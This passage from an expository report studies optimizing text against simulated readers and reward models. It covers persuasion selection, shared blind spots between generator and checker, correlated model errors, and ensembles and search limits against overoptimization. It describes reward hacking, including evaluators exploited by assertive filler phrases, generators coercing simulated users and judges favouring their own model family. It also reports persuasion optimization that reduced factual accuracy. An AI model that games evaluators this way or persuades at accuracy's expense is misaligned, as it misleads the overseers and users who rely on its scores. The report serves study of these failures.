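*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a fitted model to choose replies during live conversations. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in the three studies. In a typical conversation, an AI tried to persuade the participant of a position on a political issue, and the participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

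The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. In later conversations, the generator wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the fitted model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. New participants then chatted either with this system or with the same generator without selection. The extra change in opinion that came from selection was:

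| Generators | Candidates per reply | Extra change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models (Llama, 8 and 405 billion parameters) | 12 | +2.32 |
| Developers' models, second study | 12 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Developers' models, third study | 20 | +0.80 |

Selection produced a large gain for the open models. It raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The developers' models, which companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, gained an average of 0.63 points across both studies.

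Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' models may write more consistent replies, leaving the candidates too similar for selection to make much difference. Under the normal model used earlier, this could account for the gap. If true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, picking the highest-scoring of 12 candidates gives an expected true gain of 1.15. If the standard deviation of the true effects is halved and that of the errors stays the same, the gain falls to 0.36, a drop of about two-thirds, compared with the observed drop of 73%. Raising the number of candidates from 12 to 20 would increase the 0.36 only to 0.42.

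The developers' models may also have improved less because they were more persuasive to begin with, though they can't have been close to a ceiling. Across the studies, the conversations that a statistical model picked as most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 8.6 for the unselected GPT-4o from August 2024. The researchers also deliberately limited the selection by comparing only replies to the same prompt. Choosing among replies to different prompts might have achieved more, since telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

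Imitating successful conversations worked less well than selecting replies. The researchers trained the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, but the gain was only 0.26 points and not significant. One reason may be the optimizer's curse, since some of those conversations probably stood out because the participant happened to be easy to persuade, and a model can't learn anything useful from that.

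Selection also reduced the share of the open models' factual claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate, by 2.22 percentage points. As in El and Zou's experiment with sales pitches, the score did not reward accuracy. Training on persuasive conversations instead raised the share by 4.89 points.

False claims may not be what made the selected replies persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Selection also added an average of 1.15 factual claims per conversation. Comparing prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the added claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the fitted model must also have selected for other features.

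The study measured opinions straight after the conversation. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. That experiment did not use selection, so it can't show whether the extra points last.

### When the gains reached people

Choosing among existing texts seems safer than changing a text to suit the score. In the readability experiments, readers tended to understand the original passages better when their grade levels were lower, so a teacher who picked the passage with the lowest grade level would probably have chosen an easy one. Rewriting passages to lower their grade level brought almost no improvement in comprehension.

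When a simulator selects whole texts, the surface features it relies on usually occur together with the features that affect readers. This may be why selection worked for the brain responses and the political replies even though nobody knew exactly which features mattered. However, a large enough set of drafts will contain some that have the surface features without the ones that affect readers. The risk is greater with a generator trained by reinforcement learning, because it can learn to produce the surface features directly.

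The evidence on staying close to the training data is mixed. OpenAI's summaries got worse after their scores passed those of nearly all human-written ones, and the altered sentences in the brain study failed when they turned into word lists. But the sentences chosen from existing text worked even though their predicted responses were far outside the training range. The model that chose political replies helped the Llama models most, although it was trained on conversations with GPT-4o. Staying close to the training data may make predictions more reliable, but the candidates also have to differ in ways people respond to.

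It is harder to say how much selection is safe. When each reply is chosen from twelve candidates, the effect of selection can add up over a conversation. Each choice allows a KL divergence of up to 1.57 nats, so seven replies allow up to 11 nats, more than choosing one sentence from 7,200 allows. But there is a limit to how common selection can make a rare fault. If one reply in 10,000 contains the fault before selection, regardless of the conversation so far, at most 84 in 10,000 seven-reply conversations will contain it after selection.

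Only the summary experiment varied the amount of optimization and had people judge the results at each level. The study of political replies used 12 drafts in one experiment and 20 in another, but the generators also changed, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the extra drafts. The case for using a moderate number of drafts therefore rests mostly on the calculations and on experiments with a model in place of people.

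A fitted simulator would be most useful to the clinic for choosing among a dozen or so complete drafts that differ in substance, such as how they explain the timing of doses. Letting the generator keep rewriting one draft until the score rises would be riskier. The clinic can check without involving patients whether the winning draft's score falls within the range of scores for drafts that patients have already read. To learn whether a feature such as short sentences helps patients understand, the clinic has to change that feature and test both versions on patients, as Duffy and U'Ren did with recruits.

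## Checking for blind spots shared by the writer and the simulated reader

Limiting optimization doesn't protect the clinic from a shared blind spot, such as when the generator leaves out a fact and the simulator doesn't detect the omission.

### How a missing fact passes the check

Suppose the clinic prescribes a medicated skin patch, and the generator writes "Apply one patch every morning" without telling patients to take off the old patch first. Medical text mentions this step so often that a language model may treat it as part of applying a patch. The simulated patient learned from the same kind of text. When the clinic asks the simulated patient what it would do with yesterday's patch, it answers "remove it," and the sheet passes. A real patient who has never used a patch may leave the old one on and get too much of the drug.

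The simulated patient answered correctly, but from its training rather than from the sheet. Soós and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulated readers of science news. A model may work out the right answer from cues in the wording even when prompted to act like an average student. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies that found a "curse of knowledge" in simulated searchers and pupils.

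*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that models prompted to play young readers easily combined information from a whole text, which real children find hard. The paper proposes a simulator that can access the text only through memory modules with limited capacity. A simulated patient might then forget a dose it read three paragraphs earlier, but the model would still know from training that old patches have to be removed.

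Length seems to make the problem worse. Ma and colleagues found that their simulated patients overestimated people's comprehension most clearly on long discharge summaries. On one summary, 30% of people gave answers in two categories that the simulated patients never chose.

Asking the simulator whether anything is missing may not help much. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can detect when information has been removed from a text. The models did poorly, and the task was harder when less was missing, so a sheet that lacks one sentence is a difficult case. In *Beyond Facts* (2025), models often assumed that missing material was present, or invented it, instead of saying it was absent. Newer models may do better.

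The clinic can easily check whether the simulator is relying on outside knowledge by asking it the same questions without the sheet. If it still answers correctly, its answers are no evidence that the sheet explains the point. The clinic can also ask the simulator which sentence supports each answer. *SCOP* (2025) found that models sometimes answer a question correctly while picking the wrong supporting sentences. GPT-4o did this over seven times as often when it had to infer the answer as when it only had to locate it.

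These checks work only if someone asks about the old patch. If a model writes the comprehension questions from the finished sheet, it may leave out the same fact as the generator did. The same thing happens in software testing. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that when a language model writes tests after producing faulty code, it tends to build the faults into the tests. Fault detection was only 14%, significantly lower than with tests written independently. The clinic should therefore write its questions from the prescribing information before it sees a draft.

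### The chance that both models fail

Take any fact that a sheet should contain. Let p1 be the probability that the generator leaves it out, p2 the probability that the simulator would overlook its absence, and ρ the correlation between these two errors. The joint miss rate, which is the probability that both errors occur, is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is what the joint miss rate would be if errors were independent, and the second is the effect of correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation for events that either happen or don't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana use it for two models that check the same claims in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

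With error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint miss rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent. If the correlation between the errors (ρ) is 0.3, the joint miss rate is about 2.5%, five times as high. It can't exceed 5%, because the two models can't fail together more often than the better one fails. At these error rates, the highest possible correlation is about 0.69, so 0.3 is more than 40% of the maximum.

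Suppose 5% of the clinic's drafts have a gap in their explanation. To test the simulator, the clinic removes facts from sheets written by people, and the simulator catches 80% of the gaps. If it does equally well on the generator's drafts, 1% of all drafts have a gap and still pass. But if it catches only 20% of the gaps left by a generator from its own model family, 4% of all drafts have a gap and still pass. Assuming every complete draft passes, about 4% of printed sheets would have a gap, compared with 5% if the clinic didn't check.

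With p1 at 5% and p2 at 20%, a correlation of 0.34 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4%. The test on human-written sheets can't reveal this correlation, because a person removing facts may pick any of them, while the generator tends to leave out those that its training makes seem obvious. Rewriting a draft until it passes doesn't help either, since that repairs only the gaps the simulator detects.

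### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers studied this problem in software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate teams are not enough to make failures independent. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. If two programs are drawn at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

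p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independent ones would, even if their authors never communicate.

For example, suppose every program handles 90% of inputs correctly, and half of all programs fail on each of the remaining 10%. The average failure rate is 5%, so two programs that failed independently would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. The actual figure is 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, because a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard. A majority vote of three programs would fail on 5% of inputs, the same rate as a single program.

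A generator and a simulator do different jobs, so a fact can be hard for one and easy for the other. The same derivation then gives the probability that both fail as p1·p2 plus the covariance between how likely models are to omit a fact and how likely they are to overlook its absence. With the patch, the covariance is positive because the same background knowledge causes both errors. It could be negative for other kinds of fault, and the check would then catch more of them than independence predicts.

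Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

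Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Working at different universities didn't prevent the students from making the same mistakes, since all the common faults in the first analysis occurred at both.

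Separate programmers can make the same mistake. In one example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The joint failure rate was therefore as high as the formula allows, and using the first program to check the second would have caught none of those 37 failures.

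Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a partial replication by Hatton also found that failures were not independent. But Hatton later showed that using several versions can still make a system more reliable. A simulator with correlated errors can likewise be worth using, as long as the clinic doesn't assume the errors are independent when it calculates the benefit.

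### Errors that language models have in common

Language models often give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
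|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. (The architecture of many models on Helm is not public.)

More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models, a much larger effect than sharing a developer had. On Hugging Face, the effect of accuracy was 5.0 points. A clinic that switches to a stronger simulator should therefore expect fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining ones may match the generator's.

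A developer's name is also an imperfect guide to how closely models are related. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Shared errors affect models that grade other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same developer as the grader.

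Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that accounts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so high agreement alone doesn't show that they are alike. The measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

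Nine models then judged, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged models, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

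Building the checker differently may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They compared its ratings of essays, conversations and chatbot replies with those of people and three ordinary language models. From each of seven sets of texts, they took the 12 cases where Jev most confidently disagreed with the human rating.

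The language models gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second model of the same type, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models from the same three vendors repeated most of these errors.

But some of these errors may not be real mistakes. Among texts that several people had rated, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the models never received. Rao and Callison-Burch can't separate these explanations from a third, which is that the models share training data.

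### Choosing a simulator from another family

If models from the same family make similar mistakes, the obvious remedy is to pair a generator from one family with a simulator from another. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this reduces shared errors. They had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models in five families, judge the same true and false claims. A false agreement occurs when both models accept a false claim.

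The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. They used two methods for this, mass-mean and logistic. The results were:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean: false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic: false agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

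Pairing across families reduced the correlation with both methods, but false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with mass-mean probes and didn't fall at all with logistic ones. Reducing the correlation had so little effect because, according to the joint-miss formula, about half of the false agreements would have occurred even with independent errors, since both models were wrong fairly often.

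Two of the families contained only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs. Both were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement still differed between the two kinds of pair with mass-mean probes (9.8% and 8.9%), but it was 8.4% for both with logistic probes. The remaining difference disappeared when they compared only models of similar size.

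Individual pairs differed far more than the two groups did, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn more by measuring the shared errors of a particular generator and simulator than by checking whether they come from different companies. (Varying the pretraining of several simulators is a separate method.)

Disagreement between two models still helps find errors. In these tests, the second model disagreed with about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. Both models made the other 60%, so a developer who reviewed only disagreements would have missed them.

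### A lower bound that needs no correct answers

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without this knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one claim in each pair is true. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs in which this happens, which they call the consistency floor, is therefore a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

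Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The actual rate of false agreement is 10%, and the floor, which anyone can calculate from the models' answers, is 6%.

In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When both models do this, their answers are consistent and match each other, just as two correct answers would. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish a shared error from a correct agreement, because swapping which claim is true would turn one into the other without changing any answer.

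The floor therefore depends on how often models contradict themselves as well as how often they are wrong, so a more consistent model has a lower floor even if it makes just as many shared errors. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor captured 30% to 78% of false agreements in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%.

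For the clinic, a pair of claims might be "Most patients who read this sheet will remove the old patch" and "Most patients who read this sheet will not remove the old patch". If the generator and the simulator both accept the first claim and reject the second, the floor for this pair is zero, but both models are wrong if most patients leave the old patch on. The floor could reveal a simulator that accepts any claim the clinic gives it, but it can't detect a confident assumption about readers that both models share.

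### Shared errors about people

The studies of shared errors described so far measured wrong answers to factual questions or ratings that differed from human ones. A simulator also has to predict how people will respond, and it could be good at one task and bad at the other. For example, a model could correctly state that the old skin patch should be removed but wrongly predict that patients will know this.

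*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) gives some evidence that different models share errors. Six models from four families answered 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real survey results. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Comparing the models with one another doesn't reveal an error when they all overestimate support for an answer by the same amount.

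About 65% of the shared part was also the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Likewise, an error that is the same for two drafts doesn't change which one ranks higher. But the clinic also needs to know whether the better draft is good enough, and the error still affects that judgment. Comparing the drafts also won't reveal a fact that both leave out.

Human data can correct some of this. For each question, Zerhoudi averaged the prediction error across seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, on a scale where 1 is the whole population. Using corrections from unrelated questions increased the error to 0.246. So a clinic that has measured how patients understand dose timing can't assume that the same correction applies to instructions about old patches.

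A training method can also produce the same error in simulators from different model families. Tennenholtz and colleagues traced one error to labels that describe a user based on the whole conversation, then repeated the experiment with Qwen models in place of Gemini. After five turns, the variance of the accumulated error was 5.14 for Gemini and 3.81 for Qwen. Updating the labels at each turn and including information about the assistant reduced it far more than switching families did, to 0.05 for Gemini and 0.11 for Qwen.

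Neither experiment tests the clinic's situation. The survey respondents weren't reacting to model-written text, and Tennenholtz and colleagues didn't compare a simulator's responses to text from its own model family with its responses to text from another family.

### Testing a simulator on its own family's text

No published study appears to have directly measured whether a reader simulator misses more faults in text from its own model family than in text from another. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more strongly when one model checks another's writing, but they used fixed claims and left this question for future work. The 20% in the clinic's example is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could be much closer to 80%.

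The closest evidence comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers when it acts as a judge. A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so counting wins isn't enough to show bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how different judges rank the same medical answer. In one of its tests, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written an answer made little difference, as did removing the grading rubric.

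*Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for the same bias within model families, using judges that never grade their own answers. It also records the probability each judge assigns to an answer's wording, to see whether familiarity explains the preference. Familiarity could matter for simulated readers too, if a model can follow its own family's phrasing more easily than patients can. But evidence that a model prefers its family's answers doesn't establish that it overlooks gaps in them.

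*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but catch the same errors in outside text. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. Forcing a model to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced it by 89.3%, which suggests that the models had the knowledge to find the errors but didn't use it. A simulated patient normally receives the sheet as outside text, so it should avoid this problem. It could still overlook the missing instruction about the patch, since the sheet contains no false statement to correct.

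Ordinary audits of simulators might not reveal favouritism. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users working with AI agents on apps, documents and similar projects. For one fault, they told the simulated user to excuse a chosen agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. None of four existing evaluation methods detected this, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

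A new method by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults. Among other things, it compares the simulator's ranking of the agents with a reference ranking from another source. The researchers had instructed the simulator to show favouritism, so their experiment doesn't show that simulators favour their own family without being told to.

The clinic could run the missing test itself by having generators from two families write instructions for the same prescriptions, finding the gaps in both sets of drafts, and giving all the drafts to a simulator from each family. Switching to the other family will help if each simulator catches fewer of its own family's gaps than the other simulator does, but not if both miss the same gaps. Running both simulators on every draft is important because one generator's gaps may be harder to notice.

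The test has to use gaps that the generators produced, since gaps that a person creates by deleting facts may be easier to catch. If 5% of drafts have a gap, the clinic needs about 400 drafts from a generator to find 20. A simulator that caught 4 of the 20 would have a catch rate of 20% (95% confidence interval 6% to 44%), and one that caught 16 would have a catch rate of 80% (56% to 94%). Twenty gaps are enough to distinguish a simulator with a severe blind spot from one that catches most gaps, but too few to detect a difference as small as the one Gorbett and colleagues found between families.

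People have to find the gaps, but those who already know the subject may miss them. A pharmacist who reads "Apply one patch every morning" may fill in the missing instruction to remove the old patch, just as the models did, so the clinic needs readers who have never used a patch.

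## Reducing exploitation with more simulators and limits on optimization

Testing every draft on people who have never used a patch would take too long, so the clinic still needs a simulator to choose among drafts. To make exploitation less likely, the clinic can combine several simulators, use more varied ones, or limit how hard it optimizes for high scores. It can also retrain the simulator on patients' responses to the selected sheets.

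### Scoring each text with several simulators

A draft that fools one simulator may not fool another that makes different mistakes. Developers therefore combine the scores of several models, called an ensemble, usually by taking the mean or the lowest score. Suppose three simulators score three drafts of the patch instructions, where 0 is an average draft:

| Draft | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C | Mean | Lowest | True effect |
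|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sheet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Sheet that states the dose nine times | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | −2 |
| Sheet that never mentions removing the old patch | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 | −2 |

If the clinic has only the first two drafts, it picks the repetitive sheet when it goes by the mean score, because one very high score outweighs two low ones, and the clear sheet when it goes by the lowest score. The third sheet leaves out the instruction about the old patch, but none of the three simulators detects the omission, so that sheet wins under either rule.

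Using the lowest score can also reject a good draft because one simulator underrates it. In the earlier model with normal errors and no exploits, picking the best of 16 drafts with one simulator gives an expected true effect of 1.25. With three simulators whose errors are independent, the expected effect rises to 1.53 if drafts are ranked by their mean score, but only to about 1.4 if they are ranked by their lowest score.

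Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data to produce 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same answers.

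An ensemble of five models with different pretraining seeds worked better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest models selected Reddit summaries by mean score, the selected summaries beat unselected ones 90% of the time with the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single model. Using the lowest score was worse overall than using the mean. A bigger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A language model that had not seen the data also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models, but it detected more overoptimization after reinforcement learning.

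Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolated in the same wrong way to texts far from their training data.

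### How much correlated simulators can add

The benefit of another simulator depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of models. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, three simulators are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of simulators is worth more than two. For the clinic's best of 16, three such simulators would raise the expected true effect from 1.25 to 1.37, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 1.44.

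To estimate this correlation, the clinic needs an outside measure, such as patients' test results, in addition to the simulators' scores. Comparing models with one another can't distinguish a shared error from a correct judgement. Gorbett and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no verdicts, and Afrin and Shihab proved it for scores.

But noise in that measure looks like a shared error. If the few patients who read a sheet happen to be unusually good readers, all three simulators will seem to have underrated it. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures with independent noise. The clinic could split its patients into two groups, calculate each simulator's errors against each group's results, and take the covariance between the two sets of errors. Chance differences between the groups then cancel out on average.

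An ensemble of different model families may not withstand heavy optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes training a small Qwen model to solve school maths problems.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training with a reward based on how likely an evaluator model was to answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

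The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. Maths problems have known answers, so this decline can't be just disagreement between models. But judging a solution differs from predicting a reader's response, so reader simulators might fail earlier or later than these evaluators did.

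Ensembles also take more compute to run, since every member has to score every text. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to get a similar benefit from one model. They make several copies of parts of a reward model, train the copies to specialize, and average them back into a single network. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged model generally withstood optimization better than ensembles of four models trained with different seeds. The gold score still declined after its peak, and the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate.

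### More varied simulated readers

An ensemble doesn't help much if every simulated reader gives the same typical response. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, call this simulator collapse. A generator trained against such a simulator learns a narrow strategy that works against the simulator's usual response and does poorly with other simulators and with people. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* gives the example of a prompt that coerces a simulated user into cooperating. With enough training, the generator will find such a prompt even if it wouldn't work on a person.

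Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the answer that a base language model found more probable tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. Training on such ratings makes typical answers even more common. If several answers are equally good, the trained model's probability for each is proportional to its original probability raised to a power

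γ = 1 + α/β,

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model originally has 60% of simulated patients remove the old patch and 40% leave it on. With γ = 5, the split becomes 88% to 12%, although nothing about real patients has changed.

Verbalized sampling works around this by changing the prompt. The developer asks the model to list, say, five possible replies with a probability for each, then samples one according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested this on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The simulated donations came closer to the amounts people gave, and GPT-4.1 with this prompt matched a smaller model fine-tuned on human conversations. The simulated replies were still harder to read than people's.

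This method needs no training, but it can sample only the replies that the model lists. If the simulated patient's list omits "I leave the old patch on", sampling from it can't reveal that misreading. The probabilities the model gives for the replies may also be wrong.

Yu and colleagues tried verbalized sampling during reinforcement learning on three tasks, including the charity conversations and a customer-service test. It improved success in held-out tests by up to 9% compared with training against a single simulator. They also tried co-training, in which the generator trains against a population of simulators that are also learning, so it can't rely on one simulator's quirks. With co-training, the improvement reached 14%. Both figures are the largest gains, not typical ones, but a study with real users found a similar gain.

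Co-training costs more because the developer has to train several models at once. The simulators could also adapt to the generator in ways that people would not, so that the models do well together while moving further from real conversations. A simulator can still be exploited even if it changes during training. In the single-evaluator maths experiment, the generator was its own evaluator, so the evaluator changed throughout training, but accuracy still collapsed.

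Another way to increase variety is to train a simulator on the behaviour that role-playing models leave out. *MIMESIS* used human conversations in which people had also explained why they sent each message, and trained the simulator to show 13 kinds of behaviour found in them, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to clarify a request.

With nine held-out simulated users, agents trained this way averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points. Using the simulator's private reasoning to coach the agent raised the average to 31.1. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety, because the two simulators differ in many other ways. All nine test users were models, mostly general-purpose ones, which tend to be easier for agents than people are.

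### Limiting the search

The clinic can also keep its simulator and optimize less, most simply by drawing fewer drafts. In the earlier example, where one draft in 1,000 is an exploit, drawing 16 drafts instead of 1,000 avoids most of the exploits. But if there were no exploits, the clinic would give up almost half of the possible gain.

Quantilization, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random among the best-scoring texts instead of always taking the top one. The clinic could score a large sample of drafts to find the score that only 1% exceed, then generate new drafts until one exceeds that score and print it. The second step takes 100 drafts on average. No text becomes more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, which is the same limit as for picking the best of 100 drafts.

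A KL penalty works differently, by making the generator pay for moving away from the base distribution. The results for the clinic's example are:

| Method | Share of exploits | True gain without exploits | True gain with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Random choice from top 1% | 10.0% | 1.88 | 1.52 |
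| Random choice from top 10% | 1.0% | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| KL penalty at its best strength | 6.5% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| KL penalty, scores capped at 4 | 12% | 1.82 | 1.35 |

Choosing from the top 1% beats best of 100 because a fixed cutoff keeps the clinic from printing the winner of a poor batch. The best share is about 1.5%, which gives a true gain of 1.55. To find that share, or to choose n for best of n, the clinic would have to know how common exploits are and how much harm they do.

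The KL penalty does badly because the ideal solution multiplies a text's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At the best penalty strength, this factor is about 109 for an exploit with a score of 7, but only about 5 for a good draft with a score of 2.5. Capping every score at 4 before training removes most of this advantage. The cap is higher than 99.8% of ordinary scores, so the clinic loses little information about ordinary drafts. These figures assume that training reaches the ideal solution, which real training only approximates.

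Eisenstein and colleagues add that a KL penalty doesn't correct any of the reward model's errors. It also discourages changes that would improve the text, so they recommend combining it with a better reward model.

Early stopping means ending training before the outcome for readers gets worse. If the clinic gradually weakened an ideal KL penalty without a cap, the true gain would peak at a KL divergence of about 0.63 nats, where the average score is 1.7. The score would keep rising after that, so it can't show the clinic when to stop. To stop in time, the clinic has to give patients texts from several stages of training and measure the true gain.

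In the maths experiment, stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of problems peaked could prevent the collapse, but any later training could still exploit the evaluator's weakness. The choice of stopping point can also affect which simulator looks better. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents were trained with either a smaller or a larger simulated user. After four passes through the training data, each did better with its own simulator, but after eight passes this pattern had disappeared. This is weak evidence because the differences were within noise and each agent was trained only once.

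Limiting search protects only against rare faults. If 4% of drafts leave out the instruction to remove the old patch and the simulator scores those drafts higher, picking the best of 16 drafts can select a faulty one 48% of the time.

### Refitting the simulator on selected texts

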